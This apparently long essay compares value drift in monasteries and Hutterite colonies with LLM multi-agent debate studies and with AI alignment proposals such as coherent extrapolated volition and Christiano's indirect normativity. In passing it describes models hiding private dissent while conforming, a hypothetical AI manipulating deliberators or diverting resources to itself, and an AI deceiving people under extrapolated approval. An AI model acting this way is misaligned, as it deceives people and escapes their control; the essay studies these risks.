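Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the dilemmas on which human commenters disagreed most. Each model in a pair gave a verdict with reasons, read the other's answer and then answered again, for up to four rounds. When both answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, depending on its opponent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

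When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant. Each verdict it had already seen in the same round multiplied its odds of choosing that verdict by about nine, while Claude's odds barely changed. Debates between the two ended in agreement in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

When models began a simultaneous debate in disagreement, the overlap between the values they cited grew by 30% to 60% if they reached consensus on a verdict and by 6% to 17% if they never did. The larger increase doesn't necessarily mean that either model was persuaded, because a model that gives in may just repeat the other's reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) attempts to distinguish persuasion from conformity when models change sides.

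Newer models are also sensitive to how a discussion runs. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), each model represented a fictional person with preferences about AI policy, and the group had to agree on a budget. Models got closer to what their person wanted if they spoke late or were told to write long messages, be less cooperative or state preferences in numbers. Telling them to be more analytical made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than any of the other four models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so how much a person's views counted depended on which model represented them. Agreement is weak evidence that a group has found the better answer if members can win arguments through length and stubbornness but not through analysis.

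Agreement can also hide dissent. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes models that side with the majority in public while disagreeing in private, and that may later adopt the public answer as their own. Visible dissent prompts other models to reconsider, so each model that keeps quiet makes the rest less likely to notice a mistake. Larger groups may not help. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that in chat groups of 2 to 32 participants, all played by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the bigger groups sounded more alike and more cheerful.

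Language models have so far shown little sign of polarizing as the Colorado groups did. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested for polarization in 24 configurations and found an average shift close to zero (−0.09 scale points), though the shifts varied considerably between configurations (standard deviation 0.56). An instruction to express one's values, which should have increased polarization, led to more discussion but no more polarization.

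Models may instead pull a group toward their own leanings, whatever its members' starting values. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models in groups of three judged moral dilemmas in a more utilitarian way than single models did, giving more weight to the total good and less to rules against harming individuals. In the World Values Survey simulations of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, moderates, meaning people with middling positions on both of the survey's dimensions, made up 19.8% of the original population. After repeated conversations their share was lower with every model, at 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6% with Gemma 4. By the study's stricter measure, only 2% to 6% of the simulated people changed their values during the conversations, so most of the gap was there before they began.

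## Inspection, reform and return to the rule

Quakers took about a century to act on their founder's advice about slavery, and they might have taken longer if a few members had not kept raising it. Other communities have assigned people to look for departures from their founding values. Benedictine monks receive inspectors from other monasteries, and their reformers can appeal to the Rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in sixth-century Italy. The Hutterites gave up common property twice, the first time for more than sixty years, and some returned to it each time.

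### How a Benedictine house governs itself

Benedict told the abbot to call all the monks together before any important decision and to listen even to the youngest, but he left the decision to the abbot. The monks elected the abbot, and Benedict foresaw that a slack community might choose a man who would put up with its vices. He asked the local bishop, neighboring abbots and even ordinary Christians nearby to prevent this. He also wanted the monks to hear the Rule read aloud often, so that nobody could plead ignorance.

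A monk promises to stay in one monastery for life, so the others admit him slowly. According to *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008), a candidate lives in the monastery for a few months, spends a year as a novice and then takes vows for three years. Only then can he join for good, if the monks approve. Rost and colleagues argue that people who can hardly leave an organization need a say in running it. Full members vote on new members, large purchases and the abbot, and they elect some of the council that advises him. Abbots traditionally served for life, but some abbeys now limit them to 12 years.

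Every four or five years, delegates from the regional association of abbeys make an inspection of each house that Benedictines call a visitation. The visitors look at the accounts, the monks' discipline and whether superiors abuse their authority. They interview the monks and ask about things that people who live there no longer notice. Because the visitors are Benedictines too, they know what a monastery ought to look like, but they may overlook a departure that their own houses share. Benno Malfèr, who had been the chief visitor of the Swiss abbeys for eight years, told the researchers that he could not remember any trouble with mismanagement or self-enrichment. Either the system works very well or visitations rarely uncover such problems.

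### How long the abbeys lasted

Rost and colleagues collected data on all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The abbeys lasted 604 years on average, with surviving ones counted up to the time of the study. The researchers then left out the years before 1000, when monks did not yet follow a distinctly Benedictine way of life, and ignored temporary closures. They also counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two foundations. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years. The adjustment also removed 14 early abbeys, which had lasted only about 170 years on average by the study's figures.

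Outside force ended 53% of the 150 foundations, mostly during the Reformation and in the early nineteenth century, when German governments seized monasteries. About 26% ended because governance failed. Half of these failures were due to mismanagement, usually a combination of debt, poor discipline and a lack of recruits. In the other half, another institution took over the abbey or the monks turned it into a collegiate church, whose clergy could own private property. Another 4% closed voluntarily, and 17% still exist.

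These figures probably understate how often abbeys would have failed if outsiders had left them alone, because an abbey that a government closed in 1803 could not go bankrupt later. Rost and colleagues report almost no governance failures in the last 150 years, but few abbeys remained by then. The study has no comparison group of monasteries with different rules, so it cannot separate the effects of elections and visitations from those of large estates and the Church's protection.

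The long lives of the abbeys do not show that the monks kept Benedict's values. Benedict forbade monks to own anything, but Rost and colleagues acknowledge that monks at times had a good deal of private property and that whole monasteries sometimes lived in luxury. They say that the Benedictines always returned to Benedict's ideals, but the dates when abbeys closed are not enough to establish that they did.

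Some of the closures are better evidence about values. The monastery at Ellwangen became a collegiate church in 1460 and continued for more than three centuries without the ban on private property. The monks of the Scottish monastery in Nuremberg handed over their house in 1525, during the Reformation. The study attributes such handovers to changed attitudes and shrinking communities. Monks who had come to agree with the Reformers may have acted on their reasons more faithfully than those who stayed for the income.

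### Bad abbots at Engelberg

Inauen, Rost and colleagues (2010), in *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance*, looked more closely at Engelberg, a Swiss abbey founded in 1120. They searched chronicles for words such as "outstanding" or "incompetent" to classify its abbots as good or poor. Good abbots held office for 19.4 years on average and poor ones for 7.5. The researchers conclude that monks and visitors were able to remove bad leaders, even though abbots normally served for life. But chroniclers are also more likely to praise abbots who had more time to build and repair.

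Outsiders had manipulated the elections of 67% of the poor abbots but only 11% of the good ones. The effect of outside influence therefore seems to depend on what the outsiders want. Visitors from other abbeys wanted Engelberg to keep the Rule, while political patrons wanted an abbot who would be useful to them. The figures cannot prove this, because patrons may have been more likely to interfere when the abbey was already in trouble.

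Correction could be very slow. Johannes Kummer, who lived lavishly at the monastery's expense, left office in 1429 but returned in 1431 for another four years. Johann Strin, abbot from 1442 to 1450, wasted the abbey's fortune and spent more time with women in Lucerne than in his monastery. Ulrich Stalder, lazy and careless according to the chronicles, held office from 1478 to 1489. The people of the valley revolted against the abbey the year before he left. Inauen and colleagues suspect that one bad abbot tends to lead to another, because a damaged monastery is harder to run.

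### How austerity made monks rich

Benedict wanted monks to live simply and work with their hands, but communities that do this for generations tend to become rich. Suppose an abbey spends 70% of its income and puts the rest into land that yields 5% a year. Its income then grows by 1.5% a year and more than quadruples in a century. Monks have no children to divide the estate among, and admirers add to it by giving land in return for prayers.

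Duke William of Aquitaine founded the abbey of Cluny, in Burgundy, in 910, when local lords controlled many monasteries and discipline was often poor. He gave up his own claims to the abbey and put it under the pope's protection. Cluny's monks later reformed many other houses and became famous for their long and splendid services. Donors gave generously so that these monks would pray for them. By the end of the eleventh century the monks were building the largest church in Christendom. They spent much of the day singing and left most of the farm work to others.

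In 1098 Robert, the abbot of Molesme, led about twenty monks to Cîteaux, also in Burgundy, to follow the Rule more exactly. These monks, the Cistercians, worked in the fields and refused the rents, tithes and serfs that supported other abbeys. They preferred remote land and recruited lay brothers, who took vows but spent most of their time on manual work. This gave them large farms and a disciplined, unpaid workforce. Within two centuries many Cistercian abbeys were selling wool on a large scale and collecting the rents and tithes their founders had refused.

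The Cistercians drifted in this way despite having the best inspection system of their time. The abbot of each founding house visited its daughter houses every year, and all the abbots met annually at Cîteaux. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council ordered other monasteries to hold regular meetings and appoint visitors, with Cistercian abbots to show them how. Visitors could deal with a drunken abbot more easily than with a gradual change in which every house took part. An abbot whose own monastery collected tithes was also in a poor position to object when another monastery did so.

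Later, kings and popes gave many abbeys to absentee abbots, who took much of the income. As a boy, Armand-Jean de Rancé became the absentee abbot of La Trappe, a Cistercian house in Normandy. In the 1660s he gave up his other church incomes, became a monk and took charge of the house himself. His monks returned to manual labor, stayed silent almost all the time and gave up meat, fish and eggs. Their successors, the Trappists, became a separate order in 1892.

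All these reformers appealed to Benedict's text, but it did not settle who was right. When Cistercians accused the monks of Cluny of abandoning manual work, Cluny's abbot, Peter the Venerable, replied that Benedict had prescribed work to prevent idleness, and that monks who prayed all day were not idle. If he was right, Cluny's change was an endorsed one. But Benedict also wrote that monks are truly monks when they live by the work of their hands, which is hard to reconcile with living on tenants' rents. Rancé's reform at La Trappe recovered practices that other houses had lost, but it was also stricter than Benedict had asked monks to be. Benedict forbade only the meat of four-footed animals, allowed even that to the sick, and hoped to impose nothing harsh.

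Reform also rarely returned a whole community to its rule. Robert's companions left Molesme, and Cluny carried on much as before. The strictest members often recovered the founder's way of life by separating from the others, as happened with the Franciscans.

### Were the Carthusians different?

According to an old saying, the Carthusians never needed reform because they never became corrupt. Bruno of Cologne founded their first community in 1084 in the mountains near Grenoble. Carthusians live mostly alone, each in a small house with a garden, and come together for some services. In the 1120s Guigo, the fifth prior, wrote down their customs. To avoid the wealth that had changed other orders, he limited each community to a prior, twelve monks and sixteen lay brothers, and forbade it to own land beyond fixed boundaries.

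The saying is partly true. No reformer had to found a stricter branch, and Carthusians still live in solitude, eat no meat and get up at night to pray. But they revised their statutes several times, let some houses outgrow Guigo's limits and accepted expensive gifts. The monastery that the ruler of Milan founded for them near Pavia in 1396 has one of the most ornate marble facades in Italy. During the papal schism that began in 1378, the order split for about thirty years, with each side following a different pope.

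The Carthusians had visitors who inspected their houses and an annual meeting of priors, so they may have reformed all the time, in small steps. They also demand so much that few people join, which keeps out many who would later want an easier life. There is no record of daily life in ordinary houses over the order's nine centuries, so nobody can say how much of its reputation comes from inspection and how much from the kind of person who wants to be a hermit.

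### Do orders die of old age?

The Jesuit scholar Raymond Hostie argued in 1972 that religious orders have a life cycle. *Ciclo di vita degli istituti religiosi e ciclo di vita delle istituzioni* (Rocca, 2017) describes the theory and the response to it. Hostie thought that an order takes 10 to 20 years to form and about twice as long to consolidate. It then expands for about a century, stays stable for another century and declines for 50 to 100 years, lasting 250 to 350 years in all.

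Hostie knew that the Benedictines, Franciscans, Dominicans and others had lasted much longer than 300 years. He treated them as exceptions that had changed since their origins, had unusually strong founders or had gone through repeated reforms. This makes the theory difficult to test, because if a reform counts as a new start, an order that survives for a thousand years is no evidence against a 300-year lifespan.

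Historians found mistakes in Hostie's account of early monks and of the Dominicans. Jean-Claude Guy, another Jesuit, objected that Hostie applied the idea of a centralized order to the fourth and fifth centuries, when none existed. Carlo Fantappiè thought the comparison with a living body had replaced historical explanation. Micheline Dumont pointed out that Hostie had based his scheme only on orders of men.

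Rocca's own objection is the strongest. About 370 religious institutes disappeared between 1960 and 2010, many of them less than a century old. If age had been the cause, institutes founded at different times should have disappeared at different times. Rocca thinks that they depended on a form of religious life that had lost its place in society, so old and young institutes disappeared together. If he is right, communities don't decline on a fixed schedule, and their prospects depend a good deal on what happens around them.

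### The Hutterites lose common property and recover it

The Hutterites are Anabaptists, Protestants who baptize only people old enough to choose. In 1528 about 200 refugees were camping in a deserted village in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic. Maendel and Hofer recount in *Hutterite History Overview* that the group's stewards spread out a cloak and asked everyone to put the belongings they had brought on it. The Hutterites are named after Jakob Hutter, who became their chief elder in 1533 and died at the stake in 1536.

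In the 1540s one of his successors, the elder Peter Riedemann, wrote a confession of faith that gave reasons for sharing goods. In a passage included in Plough's *Anabaptist Readings on Community of Goods*, he argues that people who collect created things for themselves end up forgetting their creator. The Hutterites also had written orders for services, offices and workshops, and from the 1560s they compiled a chronicle to teach later generations their history.

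Hard work and shared living made the Hutterites prosperous, as they had the monks. In *Täufergemeinschaften*, a history of the Hutterites, von Schlachta (2011) estimates that more than 10,000 people lived on about 42 farms before their expulsion from Moravia in the 1620s. Nobles bought their pottery and employed their doctors. From the 1570s at the latest, this wealth conflicted with their ideal of a simple life apart from the world, and members began to keep their own money. The doctrine of shared goods became stricter as the practice weakened, and in 1605 Joseph Hauser wrote a treatise arguing that all believers must hold goods in common. Von Schlachta thinks he was writing for the Hutterites as well as their critics.

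War and persecution completed the decline of common property among the Hutterites. According to *Carinthian Revival*, a page on a Hutterite website, the communities in Hungary gave it up about 1685, and those in Transylvania, now in Romania, followed by 1690. The Transylvanians continued to call themselves Hutterites and preach the old sermons.

Outsiders revived the practice. In 1755 Empress Maria Theresa deported 275 Lutherans from Carinthia, in Austria, to Transylvania. They had refused to swear an oath of allegiance, so they received no free land and had to work as laborers. Some ended up among the old Hutterites, talked with them, read their books and became convinced that Christians had to share their goods. They set up new communities with about 50 of the old Hutterites. The newcomers had no family custom of farming privately as Hutterites to defend, and as landless laborers they had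 little property to lose.

When a Jesuit mission tried to convert the Hutterites, 60 or 70 people fled across the mountains in 1767, and most moved on to the Russian Empire in 1770. Mennonite Heritage Archives' *Hutterite Migrations in Europe* recounts that members made many trips back and brought out about 56 prisoners and the chronicle.

In 1819, after quarrels and economic trouble, the Hutterites in Russia gave up common property again. Maendel and Hofer report that by 1842 their young people could not read. That year Johann Cornies, an influential official from the Mennonites, a related Anabaptist church, moved them near Mennonite villages and helped them improve their farms and schools. They still had their own ministers and sermons, including the Pentecost teachings, which describe how the first Christians shared everything.

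One group of Hutterites restored common property in 1859, after the minister Michael Waldner had a vision of an angel telling him to do so. *Renewal*, another page on the Hutterite site, says that he and a fellow preacher, Jakob Hofer, prayed for many hours before acting. Another group followed in 1860, but some families never joined. The University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren* records that two villages went back to private ownership in 1868.

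About 1,265 Hutterites emigrated to the United States in the 1870s. Only 400 of them settled in colonies according to Maendel and Hofer, or about 425 according to Janzen (2005). Those who farmed privately organized their own congregations, most of which later joined Mennonite churches. Today's Hutterites, who numbered more than 58,000 in 2024, therefore descend largely from the minority who chose to share property. Their ancestors did change their practice when they returned to sharing, but the change lasted partly because those who farmed privately left.

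### Dividing a colony before it grows too large

Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* explains that a Hutterite colony starts planning a new one when it has nearly 150 members. It buys land and puts up buildings, and about half the people move. The Lehrerleut, one of the three main branches, draw lots to decide who goes, while the others decide by discussion. According to the Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan, a colony usually divides about every fifteen years. To double in that time, it would have to grow by about 4.7% a year, so colonies with fewer children must wait longer. South Dakota News Watch reported in August 2026 that colonies still own everything in common and still divide when they grow too large.

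One reason for a colony to divide is that large groups find it harder to make decisions together. *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, which uses 297 observations of Hutterite colony sizes, links division to limits on how many people anyone can keep track of. Neighbors in a small colony can also see who has started to keep money for himself.

Division probably also gives the colonies a regular use for the kind of surplus that repeatedly changed the monasteries. A successful abbey's income grew each century while its number of monks stayed roughly the same, so it could spend more on comfort. A colony that does well has to save for a second farm, and after the move each half has fewer people and less money. The Carthusians tried to limit their property by rule, which is harder to keep up when donors are generous.

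A planned division differs from fragmentation because both halves intend to live by the same values, but it does not prevent real splits. In 1992 the Schmiedeleut, another of the three branches, split after some members tried and failed to remove their elder, Jacob Kleinsasser. *The Schmiedeleut Split*, whose account is sympathetic to him, lists accusations ranging from misuse of church funds to disagreements about the church's direction, and mentions his support for higher education. His opponents wrote a new constitution to replace the one of 1951.

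### What made return possible

Texts mattered most when hardly anyone could remember the old practice. Someone who was 20 when the Transylvanian Hutterites gave up common property in 1690 would have been 85 when the Carinthians arrived. The newcomers could learn from books and sermons how Hutterites had once lived, and why. But in 1859, anyone over 60 had lived in a sharing community as an adult, so memory could have helped too.

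The Hutterites who stayed in Hungary gave up common property at almost the same time as the Transylvanians, but by 1781 they had all become Catholics. Jesuits there had burned their books, and no group like the Carinthians revived their communities. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of losing the books, because the Jesuits also used whippings and torture. Persecution later threatened the revived communities in Transylvania too, and they survived through people who escaped.

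Monasteries also depended on surviving members. Swiss authorities closed the abbey of Muri in 1841, and its monks started again at Gries in 1846. Several Bavarian abbeys that closed in 1803 and lost all their monks later reopened, because Benedictines elsewhere knew how to live by the Rule. A community with no sister houses can rely only on its own members and books.

Contact with outsiders helped when it brought people back to the founders' texts or kept the group alive long enough to read them. It could also have ended the Hutterites as a separate people. Von Schlachta describes how some considered joining the Moravian Brethren, a Protestant movement with similar piety but different practices. The elders resisted many such influences, and in 1629 they suppressed a movement for more intense prayer. In doing so they protected the old rules, but they also shut out people trying to renew the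 faith.

None of these conditions was enough to bring everyone back. The families in Russia who kept their private farms had heard the same sermons and received the same help from the Mennonites as Waldner's followers. Waldner had preached from the text for years, but he acted only after he had a vision.

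## Proposals to let sheltered deliberators choose values

The Hutterites who restored common property could check their way of life against texts that recorded what their founders wanted. People who want a very powerful AI to act well have no text they trust as much. Some propose specifying a process that would work out good values instead of listing the values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

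In some proposals, living people would deliberate for generations. In others, an AI would instead predict what people would conclude if they did.

### Why not write the values down?

One worry is that today's values are mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus within living memory, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify people later. His candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. If somebody in 1800 had given a powerful AI the accepted values of the day, it might have protected slavery forever.

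A list of values is also likely to be incomplete. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI ten moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so even an AI that learned ten of them perfectly would ignore the rest. For instance, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty.

Another problem is whose values would go on the list. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment that Yudkowsky helped to write, discusses the view that programmers should simply have the AI promote liberal democratic values. It suggests that they instead look for the option that least imposes their own preferences on everyone else. Yudkowsky had earlier asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side would ever adopt the other's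 values, but each could advise the other to find out what all of humanity would want if it knew more, because each expects the answer to prove it right.

This doesn't make the method neutral. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that starting the process differently might lead to different results, each of which looks best by its own standard.

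### Predicting what everyone would want

Yudkowsky illustrates his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so Yudkowsky calls B Fred's volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Similarly, humanity's volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

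An AI would work this out from what it knows about the minds of everyone alive, perhaps including a full readout of each brain. It would predict how each person's wishes would develop, including how people would affect one another. Yudkowsky did not want it to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell. It would then look for wishes that agree. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

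Yudkowsky uses distance rather than a number of years, and by distance he means how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. He wanted distant wishes to have more power to prevent things than to cause them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

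Two days after writing these rules about influence, Yudkowsky reconsidered them because people may be stuck with the programmers' first attempt if replacing a bad rule takes very broad agreement. He moved the rules out of the core of the design, although he thought some might still belong at the start. The Quakers had the same problem when their need for near-unanimity helped slaveholders delay a ban on slaveholding for most of a century.

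The prediction is also meant only as a first step. The AI would work out what humanity wants to replace the process with, which might be a different AI, a constitution or a legislative procedure. If people would not want their extrapolated wishes carried out at all, the AI would shut down.

People do not join this process and cannot leave it. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, including those of people who object. Yudkowsky considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish instead, but rejected this as a starting point because it could not be undone. A collective process can decide to let individuals go their own way, but separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules that govern how they affect one another.

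He warned that predicted wishes might turn out to be nearly random, which he called spread, or to contradict themselves, which he called muddle. If there was too much of either, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He also said he might scrap the idea in 2005.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* later suggested that it may be wiser to give the first artificial general intelligences only goals that are limited in space and time. That would postpone the question of humanity's values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a historical forerunner and does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent end point for an AI to find.

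### One person and an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define exactly the kind of process that Yudkowsky had described but did not yet know how to program. The definition starts with data from a brain scan, which would yield a mathematical description of how one person thinks. It then places this emulated person in a hypothetical environment with a computer that has no limits on speed or memory. After thinking for as long as they like, the person produces a number, and the real AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

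The emulated person can use the computer to simulate the AI and judge what it does, so the AI's behavior can affect the number. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano explains that this should let the person control the AI in detail, for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different kind of system.

No real computer could carry out this calculation, so the AI only has to reason about the likely result. Suppose it can either put out a fire at a hospital or divert the fire crews to build more computers for itself. It cannot compute the emulated person's scores, but it may be able to tell that a decent person with endless time to think would score putting out the fire higher.

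A commenter doubted that the AI could work out what the deliberation would conclude. Suppose the programmers gave the AI the brain data only in an encrypted form that it could not break. The definition would still pick out the same person, and people could still tell that this person would give torture a low score, but the AI could not learn this from the definition alone. Christiano had argued that an AI could borrow people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter found that hard to picture while nobody knows how to define "torture" formally enough for the AI to ask about it. If the objection is right, the AI would not know the result even if the deliberation went perfectly.

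Christiano expected the person to make the environment extremely pleasant and to create a community of copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. A design that begins with one mind could therefore turn into a society that the first person would have to found and govern, and could not leave. One commenter wondered whether somebody shut in a box to answer a moral question might grow resentful after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite.

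The person would have no deadline either. Christiano thought a safety net could let them run any single calculation of less than, say, a million years without risk of the system hanging. But he wanted them to be able to run calculations of any length, which rules out a general cutoff. A person who accidentally started an endless calculation might never produce an answer, with consequences he called catastrophic.

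Christiano also acknowledged that the situation could change the person's values. Someone with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realize that they were hypothetical, and might start to care more about hypothetical people. Another commenter added that if people's real values are largely selfish, the emulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of the humans outside. Others worried that the founder's values might drift, as might those of the society the founder created.

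Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the design was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not propose building it, and wrote that he did not think it "an adequate solution to the AI control problem".

### From a hypothetical person to real people

Christiano later moved toward letting real people do the deliberating, partly because of the commenter's worry that an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The problem came up again in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which is about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, such as that someone has tampered with a camera. According to a passage quoted in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, success would not be enough, because an AI that honestly answered factual questions about an action would still be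 unable to say how good the consequences were.

Using real people creates a difficulty that the hypothetical version avoided. If an AI's goal is to satisfy whatever people eventually conclude, it has a reason to steer them toward a conclusion that is easy to satisfy. Christiano sketched a way to remove that reason. At short intervals, perhaps every hour, people would look at who they had become and estimate how much of their value had been lost in the change. Much later, when they were far wiser than the original AI, they would score how well the world had turned out, from 0 to 1. The AI's goal would be to maximize

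S × (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₙ),

where S is the final score and each L is the loss in one interval.

He multiplied the terms because adding them would let good hours make up for a disastrous one. If the AI kills someone and replaces them with a robot accomplice, the loss for that hour is 100%, so the whole product is zero and no later score can raise it.

Tiny losses also compound. If people lost one millionth of their value each hour, about 80% would remain after a 25-year generation and 42% after a century. An AI that maximized the product would then have some reason to hurry the deliberation, unless people counted being hurried as a loss. Christiano thought there were many problems with combining the numbers this way.

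His 2021 proposal that AIs should compete while people deliberate is less formal. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the future. While they work out what they want, each has an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. When Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI how to use what it has gained. Alice and Bob could instead agree to stop competing until they had both decided what they want, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as war, since growth could give one of them an advantage.

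The AIs would shield Alice and Bob from the competition but not from other people. Christiano thinks people need to hear from others to reason well and stay sane. However, these conversations also let Alice mislead Bob and give each of them a motive to become smarter quickly so they can manipulate the other. He has no fully satisfactory solution. People could agree not to become smarter too quickly, or split into groups that deliberate separately for a very long time. The groups might then find it hard to meet again, since they wouldn't know whether the others had turned hostile.

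Bargaining is another weak point. While Alice and Bob are still talking, it may become obvious that Alice's AI is winning, which would give her less reason to compromise. They could arrange not to learn who is ahead until they have agreed.

Christiano's design is the one most like the communities in the historical record. He expects AI to transform the economy within a century, but he wants the deliberators to change slowly, by talking, adjusting their norms and raising one generation after another. He shares some of Wei Dai's worry that without competition, a community with bad habits of reasoning could keep its full share of the future and use it for something insane. He proposes that people notice when a choice would make them lose in open competition, and then think carefully about whether they still endorse it. He also suggests keeping some harmless rivalry, such as countries competing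 to be good places to live.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since written in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* that AI should similarly give people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and keep options open meanwhile. The researcher had never seen a proposal for AI to replace ordinary moral deliberation "that didn't seem really bad to me", and would presumably say the same of the 2012 design.

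### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose that all of humanity deliberate. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes their idea, the long reflection, as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a good life and the most flourishing society would be. He does not specify there how long this would last, or how people would decide when the debate is over and what its result is. If the whole world takes part, anyone who wants to leave has nowhere to go, and there is no outsider to point out a mistake.

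MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, his term for a state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to travelers lost in the wilderness, who can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up. Designing an ideal society directly seems unwise to him because past utopias look dreadful to later generations. But solving one urgent problem at a time gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

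MacAskill's provisional list includes conditions that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. To help a society choose its aims well, people should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, a wide range of futures should stay possible, and collective deliberation should work so that better arguments win over time. The last condition is a goal, and the list doesn't include a way to reach it. The experiments on like-minded groups suggest that a facilitator and rules can help over a few hours, but nobody has tested them over a century.

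He has also become concerned about who shapes the deliberation from outside. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he said that society was handing more and more decisions to AI systems, and that a few people at a few companies determine those systems' character. He thinks this could affect, among other things, how people begin to reflect on big decisions. People who rely on AI advisers would not be sheltered from the influence of whoever trained the advisers.

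### Who would actually deliberate?

| Proposal | Population | Duration | Isolation | Generational turnover | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive at the start, as an AI predicts them | No set time | No live deliberators to shelter | None among real people | The process can replace itself or shut down |
| Christiano's 2012 formalization | One emulated person, who may create others | No limit | Complete | Only if the person creates it | The emulated person can redirect the AI before finishing |
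| Christiano's 2021 proposal | Living people and their descendants | Until they know what they want | From competition, but not from one another | Yes | People can redirect their AIs |
| Long reflection | All of humanity | Unspecified | No outsiders | Yes, if it outlasts a lifetime | Irreversible choices wait |
| Viatopia | A whole society | Until it can choose well | Not required | Yes, if it outlasts a lifetime | Many futures stay possible |

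Only the last three proposals involve a real community. Evidence from communes, monasteries and colonies applies most directly to these, though none of those communities included all of humanity. Coherent extrapolated volition is a prediction, and the 2012 design also relies on one, because its AI only reasons about what a single mind, and perhaps a simulated society, would decide.

Predicting a deliberation avoids some of the trouble of holding one, since nobody has to live in a box for ten years and no community has to feed itself. But an accurate prediction would include any mistakes the imagined people would have made. Yudkowsky recognized this and suggested that the process might leave out social influences that people would not want it to extrapolate, such as the most appealing trash television, though someone would then have to work out which influences those are.

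### Who could overrule the result?

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. He argued that even most abolitionists of 1800 would recoil from interracial marriage if they were shown the America of 2000. He thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies people today, so a judge who rejected every horrifying future would block moral progress as well as disasters. He left open whether a judge was necessary.

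MacAskill wants the institutions of viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This protects deliberation from a dictator, but it also makes flaws in the institutions harder to fix once people discover them. Too much stability becomes lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change the values or institutions they live under. MacAskill also wants to keep many futures possible, which favors institutions that are easier to change, and he does not say how to balance the two aims.

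*Position* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no deliberation could override. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deceptions, which the minimum standard would forbid. The paper argues that nearly any set of goals needs these four things to succeed. This is most convincing for accuracy and competence, which any process for working out values already relies on. The paper grants that honesty and predictable rules have no such guarantee. Someone therefore has to specify those two directly, based on present values, which is what indirect normativity was meant to avoid.

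## Which causes of drift would remain under ideal conditions

Closed communities changed under pressure from debt, persecution and the deaths of their founders. Sheltered deliberators might face none of these. Their designers could give them very long lives, plenty of resources and a complete record of everything anyone said, or could run them as simulations. These advantages would remove some causes of change, leave others in place and make a few worse.

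| Cause of change | Long life | Ample resources | Perfect records | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Slower turnover, but more time to leave | Fewer leave for money, more over beliefs | Little effect | Designers can forbid it |
| Copying | Mostly stops | Little effect | Fewer errors | Random errors vanish, shared ones spread |
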